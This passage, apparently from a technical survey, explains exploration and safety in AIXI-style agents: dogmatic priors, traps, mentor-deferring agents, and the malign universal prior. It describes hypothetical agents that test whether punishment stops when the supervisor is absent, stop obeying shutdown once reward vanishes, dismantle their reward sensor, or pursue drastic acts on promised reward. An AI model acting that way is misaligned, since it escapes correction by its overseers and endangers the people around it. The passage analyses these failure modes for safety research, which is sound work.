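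A dogmatic prior can only delay BayesExp's exploration. In the earlier example, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that an untried lever leads to hell. If the only other possibility is that the lever gives a reward of 1, a single pull would reveal which is true, and the expected information gain is about 0.08 bits (the result of a fair coin toss gives 1 bit). The agent's confidence doesn't change while it follows the default policy, so the expected gain stays the same. The threshold keeps falling, and once it is below 0.08 bits, BayesExp starts to explore, however low the expected reward.

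Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933, explores without measuring information. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. It therefore acts on an environment with a weight of 0.01 in about one draw in 100. AIXI averages over all environments before each decision, so an environment with that weight may never affect what it does.

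This is enough to overcome the version of the dogmatic prior that pairs each environment with a punishing copy. Suppose the copies have a combined weight of 0.99 and the best policy in every original environment is to leave the default. Each draw then has a 1 per cent chance of making the agent leave, so the chance that it has left after 500 draws is more than 99 per cent.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's value and the best attainable value approaches zero. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its regret (the total reward it has missed compared with the best policy) grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step approaches zero.

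None of these agents achieves the strong version. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy can achieve it without randomising, for any usual discount function, because a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long explorations, and its environment may change afterwards. An agent that randomises can explore with probability 1/t at step t, and it then explores infinitely often even though the probability approaches zero.

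*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this to construct Inq, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At every step, Inq considers "expeditions", the most informative plans of one step, two steps, three steps and so on. It may also continue an expedition that it could have started earlier. The probability of taking an expedition's next action is proportional to the information Inq expects from the whole expedition, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)) for an expedition of m steps. The cap is 1/2 for one step, 1/12 for two and 1/36 for three. Inq doesn't commit to finishing an expedition, so completing a three-step expedition requires three separate random decisions to explore.

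Under Inq's prior, the total information to gain is finite, so the expected gain from every expedition approaches zero, and so does the probability of exploring. By the time it rarely explores, Inq can predict the results of any course of action over any fixed number of steps, including actions it rarely takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's value approaches the best attainable value with probability 1 in every computable environment if its horizon stays bounded. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) adds that simpler exploration strategies work only in a much more restricted set of environments.

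Leike and Hutter also mention optimism, which Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter studied in 2012. In its simplest form, an optimistic agent has a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. It picks the environment in which it could get the highest value and follows the best policy for it. If its observations and rewards keep matching that environment, the agent does as well as it hoped. If one contradicts it, the agent removes that environment from the list and picks again. With ten candidates, this can happen at most nine times. The agent that gave the good case a weight of 0.2 and feared hell would pull the lever immediately under this rule, which ignores the weights and uses only the most favourable candidate.

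### Exploration at any price

Leike and Hutter doubted that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, because it requires excessive exploration. BayesExp has to take actions even when they are known to be very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also satisfy the criterion by walking into a trap, since the criterion compares it only with what is still attainable. Lattimore and Hutter had already noted this flaw in both versions of their definition and thought it probably unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps. In 2015, Leike and Hutter left the choice of a good criterion open.

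The untried lever illustrates both objections. BayesExp may pull it while still 99 per cent sure that it leads to hell. If that belief is correct, the agent receives no reward from then on. No policy could do better from that point, so the agent counts as optimal.

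## What does an agent risk if it explores enough to correct its prior?

If the untried lever turns out to be harmless, BayesExp will still take other risks, because asymptotic optimality requires an agent to keep exploring for as long as it exists. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the true environment, such an agent eventually either causes its own destruction or loses every opportunity to do so.

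### Every accessible catastrophe

The theorem covers any event whose occurrence can be determined from a complete history, such as "the robot falls down the stairs at some point". For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, each such event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1.

An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation recurs forever and some fixed plan, carried out from that situation, causes the event with at least a fixed probability. For example, a delivery robot might pass the top of a staircase every day and have at least a 1 per cent chance of falling if it drives forward there. The theorem implies that the robot will eventually fall unless the opportunity disappears, for instance because someone walls off the staircase or the robot gets stuck in a lift forever.

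Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent's loss of the ability to destroy itself "incapacitation". A chess program loses nothing else when it lacks this ability, but a person or an advanced robot can hardly lose it without losing most other abilities, since even a pen gives a person the means. The theorem applies whether destruction means that all future rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect anything, or something else.

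The proof starts by showing that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the robot drives forward at the top of the stairs seven times without falling and then never does so again, though it still passes them every day. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the robot drives forward there for the eighth time, and then become heaven. The robot never makes an eighth attempt, so it behaves the same way in both environments and collects the same rewards. In the second environment, the best attainable value is 1 every time the robot passes the stairs. The robot's own value stays below that by a fixed margin, so it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

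For a plan of several steps, the proof adds one step at a time. The agent must take the first step infinitely often, so it is infinitely often in a position to take the second, and so on.

If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of making the robot fall, the chance that it has not fallen is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. The robot keeps trying even if it knows the exact risk, because no amount of experience rules out that the next attempt will lead to heaven.

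The second environment in this proof is like the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior, except that the agent can reach heaven instead of hell. An asymptotically optimal agent must allow for this environment, however little weight the prior gives it.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on the No Heaven assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not get arbitrarily close to 1. The agent can still receive the highest reward infinitely often. For example, if the reward is 0 at every tenth step and 1 at all others, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 never has a value above about 0.94.

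The assumption excludes worlds in which the agent receives nearly full reward forever. An agent in such a world has almost nothing left to gain and can stop exploring without violating the criterion. Designers could try to create this situation by permanently granting the agent near-maximal reward, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter remark that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. It also wouldn't restrain Thompson sampling, BayesExp or Inq, which try everything even when permanent near-maximal reward is available.

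The result is slightly milder for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. For them, every event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means that the dangerous situation takes up a positive share of all steps in the long run. A robot that reaches the staircase once every hundred steps meets this condition, but one that reaches it only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not, so it could avoid falling forever without contradicting the theorem.

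These agents can be destroyed and still count as optimal, because optimality compares them with the best value still attainable, which is 0 for a robot lying broken at the bottom of the stairs. Regret is a stricter standard because it compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning. Researchers already knew that agents designed to keep regret low in trap-free environments fall into traps where there are any. The theorem shows that agents meeting a much weaker standard do too.

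An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump from a great height to find out whether it could fly. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the matter and might be missing a great deal.

AIXI can stop exploring before it knows whether a risky action would ever be rewarded. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider this reasonable and illustrate it with an agent whose prior is not dogmatic. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent initially considers the second case 50 per cent likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that the action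 will never give 1 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, which is less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent settles on the safe action.

### Two environments that no agent can tell apart in time

Even a careful agent cannot, in general, explore just long enough to find the traps and then stop. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with a pair of environments much like Hutter's example of heaven and hell. In one environment, action a gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, a and b are swapped.

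The agent has no evidence when it chooses its first action, so it must choose the same way in both environments. Suppose it takes action *a* with probability *p* and then has about 1,000 steps left. It loses about 1,000 × (1 − *p*) in expectation in the first environment and about 1,000 × *p* in the second. These losses total about 1,000, so at least one is about 500 or more. Choosing at random can spread the loss between the environments but cannot reduce the total. The larger loss grows in proportion to the agent's lifetime, so its average loss per step cannot approach zero in both environments.

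A prior only determines in which environment the agent incurs the loss. An agent that gives the first environment a weight of 0.9 takes action a, which is perfect there and ruinous in the second. A dogmatic prior that deters the agent from trying anything other than a has the same effect. If the designer chose a because of real knowledge about the world, the agent benefits from that knowledge, but if the choice was arbitrary, the agent is safe only by luck.

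The missing knowledge must therefore come from outside the agent's own trials. Kosoy points out that people already have this knowledge for any task a person can accomplish. They can write it down as a formal specification, or the agent can learn it from them while it works. Much of what people know is intuitive and hard to formalise, which favours having the agent learn from them.

### A forced learning phase

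Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component can reduce the lasting bias in AIXI's prior. Human operators could provide this exploration by overriding the agent's controls during a "pure learning" phase, before they let it act for itself. A long enough phase might bring agents with different universal priors to the same conclusions, although an absurd prior might require an extremely long phase.

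A single forced departure from the default policy can be enough to correct a standard dogmatic prior. But a designer could spread the prior's weight over many environments, each of which turns into hell only after its own sequence of 20 left or right turns. There are more than a million such sequences, and following one refutes only the environment tied to it.

Another problem, besides length, is that operators will never force some actions. An agent that runs a nuclear power station might have a prior that gives a weight of 0.4 to an environment identical to the real one, except that a meltdown leads to heaven. The operators can force a thousand harmless actions without changing this environment's weight relative to that of the true one. If the agent values normal operation at 0.3, it will cause a meltdown as soon as the operators return the controls.

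This also counts against convergence as a goal. For two agents to reach the same beliefs whatever their priors, each must test everything on which their priors could differ, including whether a meltdown leads to heaven. Suppose two physical theories fit all the evidence so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the planet if one of them is true. Whether anyone should run the experiment depends on how plausible that theory is, and an agent that runs it regardless of its prior ignores the only reason it could have had not to.

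The right amount of forced exploration depends on the prior, which weakens the argument that designers can choose a sensible amount more easily than a sensible prior. A fixed rate of exploration applies equally to an unfamiliar door and an unfamiliar switch in the reactor's control room, while a good prior would make the agent curious about the door and cautious about the switch. An agent with such a prior would explore as much as it should without being forced.

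The learning phase is therefore useful for priors that are almost good enough, meaning that a limited number of safe experiments would correct them. The operators must then know which experiments are safe. An agent could infer some of that knowledge from their choices, since the operators never force a meltdown, but it misses this information if it learns only from the results of the forced actions.

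### Learning from what a mentor avoids

Kosoy designed an agent that does use this evidence. In each round, the agent either acts directly or delegates to a mentor, which Kosoy calls an advisor. When it delegates, the mentor's action affects the environment as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and the result.

The mentor has to meet two conditions:

- It never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap.
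- In every state, it takes an optimal action with a probability above some fixed number ε.

A mentor that meets both conditions is "ε-sane", but it need not be skilled. In a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, a mentor that pulls arms at random qualifies if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would do badly, so the agent also has to learn to do better than the mentor.

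The agent considers a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and the mentor's policy in it. It uses a version of Thompson sampling to propose actions. Before taking one, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it; otherwise, it delegates to the mentor. The agent also removes any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, so that a very unlikely one can't make it delegate forever.

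This solves the problem of the two environments in one step. The agent starts by delegating to the mentor, because each action is a trap under one of the two hypotheses. If the mentor takes a, the agent can rule out the environment in which a is a trap, since a sane mentor would never take it there. The agent then knows that b is dangerous, although no one has tried it, and takes a on its own from then on.

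Kosoy's bounds depend on α = 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent's horizon is roughly 1/α steps, and the total discounted reward at stake is also roughly 1/α. The regret grows no faster than α^(−3/4), so the share of the reward lost shrinks at least as fast as α^(1/4). The number of delegations grows like α^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the share lost becomes ten times smaller, and the number of delegations rises about tenfold.

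The constants in front of these rates can be large. With 100 times as many hypotheses, the bound on regret becomes more than 1,000 times larger. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions, so it does not extend to the class of all computable environments. Finally, the agent's safety depends on its assumption about the mentor being correct. If the mentor takes action a by mistake in the environment where a is a trap, the agent is trapped immediately.

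### An agent that explores only through its mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee in response to their theorem. It works in all computable environments and acts like AIXI most of the time, but it never explores on its own. When exploration seems worthwhile, it lets a mentor choose the action.

Mentee has one prior over environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. From these it calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor takes over for one step, two steps and so on, and it defers with a probability that rises with the expected information. The formula closely resembles Inq's and has the same caps. For a single step, the contribution to the probability is

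½ × min(1, η × expected information)

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With η = 0.1 and an expected gain of 2 bits, this term equals 0.1. Inq calculates what it would learn from the most informative plan, while Mentee calculates what it would learn from watching its mentor.

If Mentee's horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting, two results hold with probability 1:

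- The probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero.
- In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the value of the mentor's policy from the same point.

The first holds because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, which is also why Inq's exploration dies out. The second holds because, once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what both the mentor's policy and its own would earn. It chooses the policy that looks best, so it won't keep doing worse than the mentor.

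Both results hold however the prior distributes its weight, as long as the true environment and the mentor's policy each have some. Mentee could therefore start with 99 per cent of its weight on a punishing environment and still catch up with its mentor. If the mentor leaves the default policy and hell doesn't follow, Mentee loses its fear, just as it would after a forced action. The fear can last forever if the mentor never leaves the default, and Mentee is then guaranteed only the reward that the default earns.

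Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and was at least five moves from the start. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step once the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The agents planned six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 and initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap.

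Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, because it could return to a dispenser while the mentor wandered. Mentee deferred on about 6.7 per cent of steps, to a mentor with perfect knowledge of the traps. The comparison did not include AIXI, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage over the other agents could be gained just by being reluctant to explore.

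Cohen, Catt and Hutter would prefer to let a mentor veto dangerous actions if the mentor can recognise every one as it comes up, because vetoes interfere less with the agent. They designed Mentee for cases in which the mentor can't. For example, a pilot may never have flown a complicated series of manoeuvres because it is unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed it. An agent that defers to the pilot would still avoid those manoeuvres.

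However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee may still walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs, if those beliefs generalise badly. The guarantee about its value does not rule this out, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could earn from the same point, and a mentor who took over in hell would earn nothing either.

### Limited help without a prior over environments

Later work sets an objective under which an agent can't make up for such mistakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Small risks therefore compound, and an agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting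 through 1,000 steps.

Their agent has no prior over environments and never sees its payoffs. It learns only by asking a mentor what to do, and it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Under this assumption, an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there, with a difference at most proportional to the distance between the situations. For example, if the constant of proportionality is 0.1 and the situations are 0.2 apart, copying the earlier action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

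Plaut and colleagues prove that this is not enough, because in the worst case an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could avoid one with certainty. The mentor's policy must also come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if, for example, the best possible learner would make only a limited number of mistakes in predicting the mentor's actions, whatever situations it met. Then, as the time horizon grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with its mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

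An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it is allowed to do nothing useful, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to reward. Their agent may enter states from which it can never return, nobody resets it, and the number of possible states may be infinite. They measure regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and letting each follow its own path. This compares an agent that enters hell on the first step with a mentor who didn't, so every step the agent spends there counts as a loss.

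The algorithm runs an ordinary learning method in the background and checks each action it proposes. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the agent asked for help and the mentor took the same action. If that situation is close enough, the agent goes ahead. If not, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per step and the rate of asking both approach zero.

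The rate of questions can fall slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the total number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Leaving out constants, this is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1, and about 530,000 for n = 10. The agent also aims only to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible reward even with a poor mentor, as long as the mentor is safe and sometimes takes the best action.

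These agents depend on someone's measure of similarity rather than on a reference machine. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, however, a good measure has to place them far apart. The agent needs to know only how far the present situation is from those it has asked about, not the whole measure. If the measure wrongly places a dangerous spot close to a harmless one, the agent will treat the dangerous spot as harmless and won't ask about it.

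## Does a dogmatic prior make an agent safe?

An agent that asks for help needs a mentor who is there whenever it is unsure. A dogmatic prior seems to protect an agent without one, because the agent never tries anything outside its default policy. The argument that this makes the agent safe has four premises:

- Some departures from the default policy cause a disaster that nobody can undo.
- The agent cannot tell in advance which departures these are.
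- A dogmatic prior prevents every departure as long as the default's expected value stays above the threshold ε.
- The default policy is itself acceptable.

If all four conditions hold, the agent avoids every disaster it could reach only by departing from the default, for as long as the default yields enough reward.

Leike and Hutter's theorem shows only that the prior prevents departures. An agent with this prior would be just as afraid in a world with no traps. The evidence that departures can be final and hard to recognise comes from other work, such as Kosoy's two environments and the proof in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that thorough explorers run into every catastrophe that stays accessible.

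In practice, an agent can often tell a safe departure from a dangerous one, for example by watching other machines. But this evidence doesn't reduce the fear that a dogmatic prior creates, so the agent also avoids departures that it has good reason to consider safe.

### Any policy can be the default

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the default policy is good, since the proof requires only that a computer can carry it out. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and receives rewards for output. Its default policy releases waste into a river and has an expected value of 0.6. Closing the outlet departs from that policy, so with ε = 0.01 the agent values closing it at no more than about 0.0099 and keeps polluting. Doing nothing is also a harmful default if the agent runs a hospital's ventilators.

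A default can also become harmful when the world changes. Suppose an agent controls the ventilation in an office building and receives rewards for saving energy. Its default policy recirculates the indoor air, which is harmless until a pipe starts to leak gas. The energy savings continue, so the default's value stays high. Even if the agent correctly forecasts that the people inside will lose consciousness, it won't open the vents, because it expects hell if it does.

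The designer could have prevented this. A policy specifies an action for every possible history, so the default could have included an instruction to open the vents when a gas alarm sounds, and the prior would have kept the agent following that instruction too. But designers can only include responses they think of.

It is harder to guarantee that an agent will obey an instruction to shut down. If the agent expects no reward once it is off, the default's value falls to about zero when an operator presses the button. The guarantee then no longer covers the agent's next action, which is its response to the button. To keep the agent obedient, the designer would have to go on rewarding it for staying off.

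In the ventilation example, the agent fears low reward and has no concern for the people in the building. The hell in a dogmatic prior means rewards of 0 for the agent, and other people's losses count only if they change those rewards. The fear can even prevent a rescue, as when a warehouse robot's default route crosses an aisle where a worker has fallen. If the default doesn't include an instruction to stop, the robot would have to depart from it to stop, so it drives on.

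*The Problem with AIXI* describes a supervisor who tries to teach AIXI to avoid a cliff by punishing it more severely the closer it gets. AIXI notices that the supervisor's hands approach the punishment button before each punishment. It suspects that the punishments will stop when the hands are gone, tests this at the first opportunity, and finds that it was right. An agent with a dogmatic prior would not run the test, because it expects hell whether or not anyone is watching. But it too avoids the cliff only because it expects a low reward. If it stopped expecting hell, it would care about the damage from a fall only to the extent that the damage would lower its reward.

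If a designer has a policy that is acceptable in every situation the agent will meet, the designer could run that policy directly. An agent with a dogmatic prior takes the same actions while the guarantee holds, so the prior makes a difference only after the guarantee lapses or an accident ends the agent's fear of exploring.

### When the reward sensor fails

The guarantee no longer holds once the default's expected value falls to ε or below. Leike and Hutter remark that the agent then doesn't have much to lose, but the people around it still may. Because the agent judges its prospects by the rewards it receives, they can also look hopeless when nothing is wrong with the default.

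Suppose the default gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 at each step and 0 otherwise. Then the sensor that reports the rewards breaks and reports 0 from that point on. At first the agent assigns a probability of only 0.001 to the rewards having stopped for good, but every further 0 raises that probability. With ε = 0.01, the default's expected value falls below the threshold after 29 zeros in a row.

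The agent delays leaving the default. Suppose its best alternative is to take the sensor apart, which has an expected value of 0.5 under ξ. Since ξ has a weight of about 0.0099, the agent values this at about 0.005. With a discount factor of 0.9, it waits a little longer in case the rewards return, and takes the sensor apart after 35 zeros. It does so even though it is 99 per cent sure that this leads to hell and its information is at its worst.

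A smaller ε delays the lapse. If ε is one in a billion, the guarantee in this example lasts for 74 zeros instead of 28, and longer if the agent thinks that someone may repair the sensor. For a task of fixed length, the designer can remove the problem by choosing a small enough ε, as in the proof that AIXI can imitate any computable policy. However, the agent cannot tell from its rewards alone whether the sensor or the default policy has failed, so a smaller ε also keeps it on the default policy for longer after that policy has stopped working.

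### Departures by accident

An agent that never chooses to leave its default may still leave it by accident. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) gives two ways an agent's behaviour can differ from its learned policy. The agent may damage its actuators, the parts that carry out its actions, or engineers may introduce errors when they compress the policy to fit limited hardware. If such faults cause a departure once in a million steps on average, the chance of at least one departure in three million steps is about 95 per cent.

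If the agent makes any such departure and hell does not follow, it loses all of its fear. Suppose a delivery robot turns left where its default is to turn right, and then receives its usual reward. The robot has learned nothing about whether the staircase at the end of the corridor is dangerous, yet it now judges the staircase by ξ alone. Its operators may not notice the change, since the robot will keep following the default for as long as that looks best under ξ.

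Whether an accident has this effect depends on what counts as the agent's action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. The paper compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. If the robot's history records the commands it sends to its wheels, then a robot whose wheel slips has still sent the command its default required. The slip counts as an event in the environment. The punishing environment predicts that event exactly as well as ξ does, so the agent remains afraid to deviate from its default.

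If the history instead records how the robot moved, the slip counts as a departure and the fear ends. A designer can therefore protect the fear from mechanical faults by recording commands rather than movements. This doesn't help when the command itself is wrong, for instance because of a compression error.

### A prior that makes an agent reckless

Leike and Hutter's lemma lets a designer add a large weight on any environment in the class, so the designer can also make the agent expect heaven after a drastic act. Let μ (mu) be an environment that copies ξ until the agent destroys the sun, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The mixture ½μ + (ε/2)ξ is universal for the same reason that a dogmatic prior is. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure that destroying the sun leads to heaven.

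Destroying a star would take a long plan, so this belief affects only a far-sighted agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, a heaven that starts after 100 steps is worth about 0.00003. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a heaven that starts after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.905, or 0.896 after allowing for the agent's 1 per cent doubt. If its default is worth 0.3, the agent will try to destroy the sun even if it receives no reward in the meantime.

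Safe training cannot change this belief, just as it could not correct the agent that expected a nuclear meltdown to lead to heaven. μ and ξ agree on every history in which the sun survives, so only the sun's destruction would test the belief.

A designer can also threaten the agent with hell for not carrying out the drastic act. For example, an environment could copy ξ for 10,000 steps and then become hell unless the agent has carried out the act by then. Operators can refute this threat by keeping control of the agent until the deadline has passed, but not if the deadline lies beyond the longest training they can run.

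Training can even make an agent more dangerous if its prior includes both a feared punishment and a hoped-for reward. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to an environment that punishes every departure from the default, 0.05 to one that copies ξ but rewards a drastic act with heaven, and 0.05 to ξ itself. The default is worth 0.3. The drastic act takes one step and is worth at most 0.1, so the agent doesn't do it.

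Suppose the operators now force one harmless departure, and the agent is not punished. This rules out the punishing environment but gives no evidence against the one that rewards the drastic act. The two remaining environments now have a weight of 0.5 each, so the drastic act is worth at least 0.5. If the agent can get no more than 0.4 without it, its best plan includes the act.

A designer can therefore make an agent cautious or reckless by choosing where to put extra weight in its universal prior. It is a separate question whether the heavens and hells balance out in a prior that nobody has deliberately skewed.

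### Threats that nobody designed

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that an ordinary universal prior may be "malign", in the sense that intelligent beings could place threats and promises inside it without its designer's help. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument and the main objections.

A universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs. A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent life may evolve. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify such a universe, while the circumstances of an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information. The inhabitants might infer that someone elsewhere uses a universal prior to make decisions. They could then simulate that decision-maker's world, reproduce its observations accurately, and intervene after a decision they care about. The program needs no extra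 code for this plan, because the inhabitants devise it themselves.

In a comment under Xu's post, Kosoy described how such simulators could threaten hell for inaction and promise heaven for a drastic act. Suppose you become convinced that they will send you and your family to hell unless you stab your family, but that if you do, they will revive everyone and send you all to heaven. Another participant suggested that an AI system should stop and consult its supervisor when a plan seems good in some ways and awful in others. Kosoy replied that a system that stops at every small conflict would never act. If it tolerated some conflict, he argued, it would act on the simulators' hypothesis because it would consider that hypothesis astronomically more likely than the truth.

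Critics doubt that simulated beings could influence the prior. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings who live inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does.

Michael Cohen argues in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the inhabitants couldn't know which events in their universe determine the program's output. In Cohen's example, a machine has 80 output instructions, and each may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. This leaves about 10³⁸ equally likely possibilities, even for inhabitants who understand the rest of the machine perfectly. Christiano replied that the inhabitants could try to influence many possible outputs at once, and that they would only have to do better than programs that read their output from one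 particular camera on Earth, which are also complicated.

Civilisations with different goals might also cancel one another out. Xu answers that the simplest may have most of the influence, because weight falls exponentially with complexity. Alternatively, 100 equally influential civilisations could each intervene with 1 per cent probability, so they would rarely interfere with one another.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously after initial scepticism. A predictor that uses the universal prior does not expect to be running on a computer, so it needs to explain why its observations come from a robot and not from the inside of a star. The existence of simulators interested only in decision-makers would explain this.

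Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about other universes. Wyeth also expects their hypothesis to lose weight as important decisions pass without any intervention. This last point is weaker for threats, because simulators who punish only disobedience would never intervene against an agent that obeys, and the agent would see no evidence against them.

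In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) gives a version of the argument that does not depend on program lengths. A government asks an AI oracle whether its president will later approve of going to war with an alien civilisation or of giving in to its demands. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of many simulations that take few resources to run, created by beings whose values resemble the aliens'. It expects these beings to show it an approving president if the government gives in, so it predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

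Matolcsi's main remedy is to weigh decisions by what is at stake as well as by probability. A civilisation that decides wrongly in the real world could lose large parts of its universe, while in a short simulation it would lose very little. AIXI can't use this remedy because it counts only its own rewards, and a reward of 1 is worth the same to it in a simulation as anywhere else.

In the comments on Wyeth's post, one person proposed that an agent refuse such demands on principle, since simulators gain nothing by threatening an agent that ignores them. Another objected that an agent needs a prior to understand its situation, and that the simulators' hypothesis would look to it like any other belief about the world. AIXI only maximises expected value, so it has no principle of refusing such demands.

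A dogmatic prior would protect the agent from these threats for a while. Any simulators belong to ξ, which has a weight of about 0.0099 in the earlier example, so a heaven they promise for a departure is worth at most 0.0099. They could still end the guarantee by threatening hell for following the default, which lowers the default's expected value. For a default otherwise worth 0.3, the threat would need a probability of about 97 per cent under ξ. After an accident removes the designer's fear, the agent is left with ξ and any threats it contains.

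### Where the protection holds

Suppose an agent steers a ship through a minefield for a few hours, and its default policy follows a channel that a navy has already swept. Leaving the channel could destroy the ship, and the water looks the same on both sides of the boundary. The agent can't find out for itself where the mines are, but its designer knows a route without any. The voyage is also short enough for the designer to choose an ε that covers all of it, even if the reward sensor fails on the way.

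The crew still has to watch for accidents. If the agent issues a wrong command and the ship leaves the channel without hitting a mine, the agent loses its fear of all the water outside the channel. The crew must then take over, or restore the agent's earlier beliefs before it continues. Someone must also be ready to intervene if a mine drifts into the channel, unless the default includes a response to that.

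The crew could get the same behaviour from an ordinary autopilot that follows the channel. A dogmatic prior has an advantage when the designer wants the agent to abandon its default once the default becomes worthless. Suppose a distant space probe is rewarded for the data it sends home, and its default policy forbids risky manoeuvres. If its antenna jams permanently, the default earns no further reward. Firing the thrusters to shake the antenna loose might destroy the probe, but the mission is already lost and nobody is near enough to get hurt. The designer would then want the guarantee to lapse, provided the antenna really has jammed and the fault is not in the reward sensor.

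## Can caution come from the decision rule instead of the prior?

An agent with a dogmatic prior is cautious because it believes that almost any departure from the default policy leads to hell, which its designer probably doesn't believe. The designer could instead leave the agent's beliefs alone and change how it acts on them. AIXI averages over environments, so if an action leads to hell in an environment with a weight of 0.01, this risk lowers the action's value by at most 0.01. A more cautious decision rule can reject the action because of that same risk.

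### Two rules from economics

Economists developed such rules for situations where a person can't settle on a single probability. They call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the probabilities are known.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived one rule from axioms about preferences. The agent has a set of priors instead of one, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Suppose the left lever always gives 0.5, and the right lever gives 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and otherwise 0. The right lever's lowest expected reward is 0.4, so the agent pulls the left one. An agent with a single prior in the middle of the range would expect 0.65 from the right lever and pull it.

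The rule also gives the agent a reason to hedge. Suppose between 30 and 70 per cent of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black. A bet on either colour has, at worst, a 0.3 chance of winning. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, its chance of winning is 0.5 whatever the urn contains. The maxmin agent therefore prefers the coin toss to either bet, while an agent with a single prior never does better by tossing a coin than by making its preferred bet.

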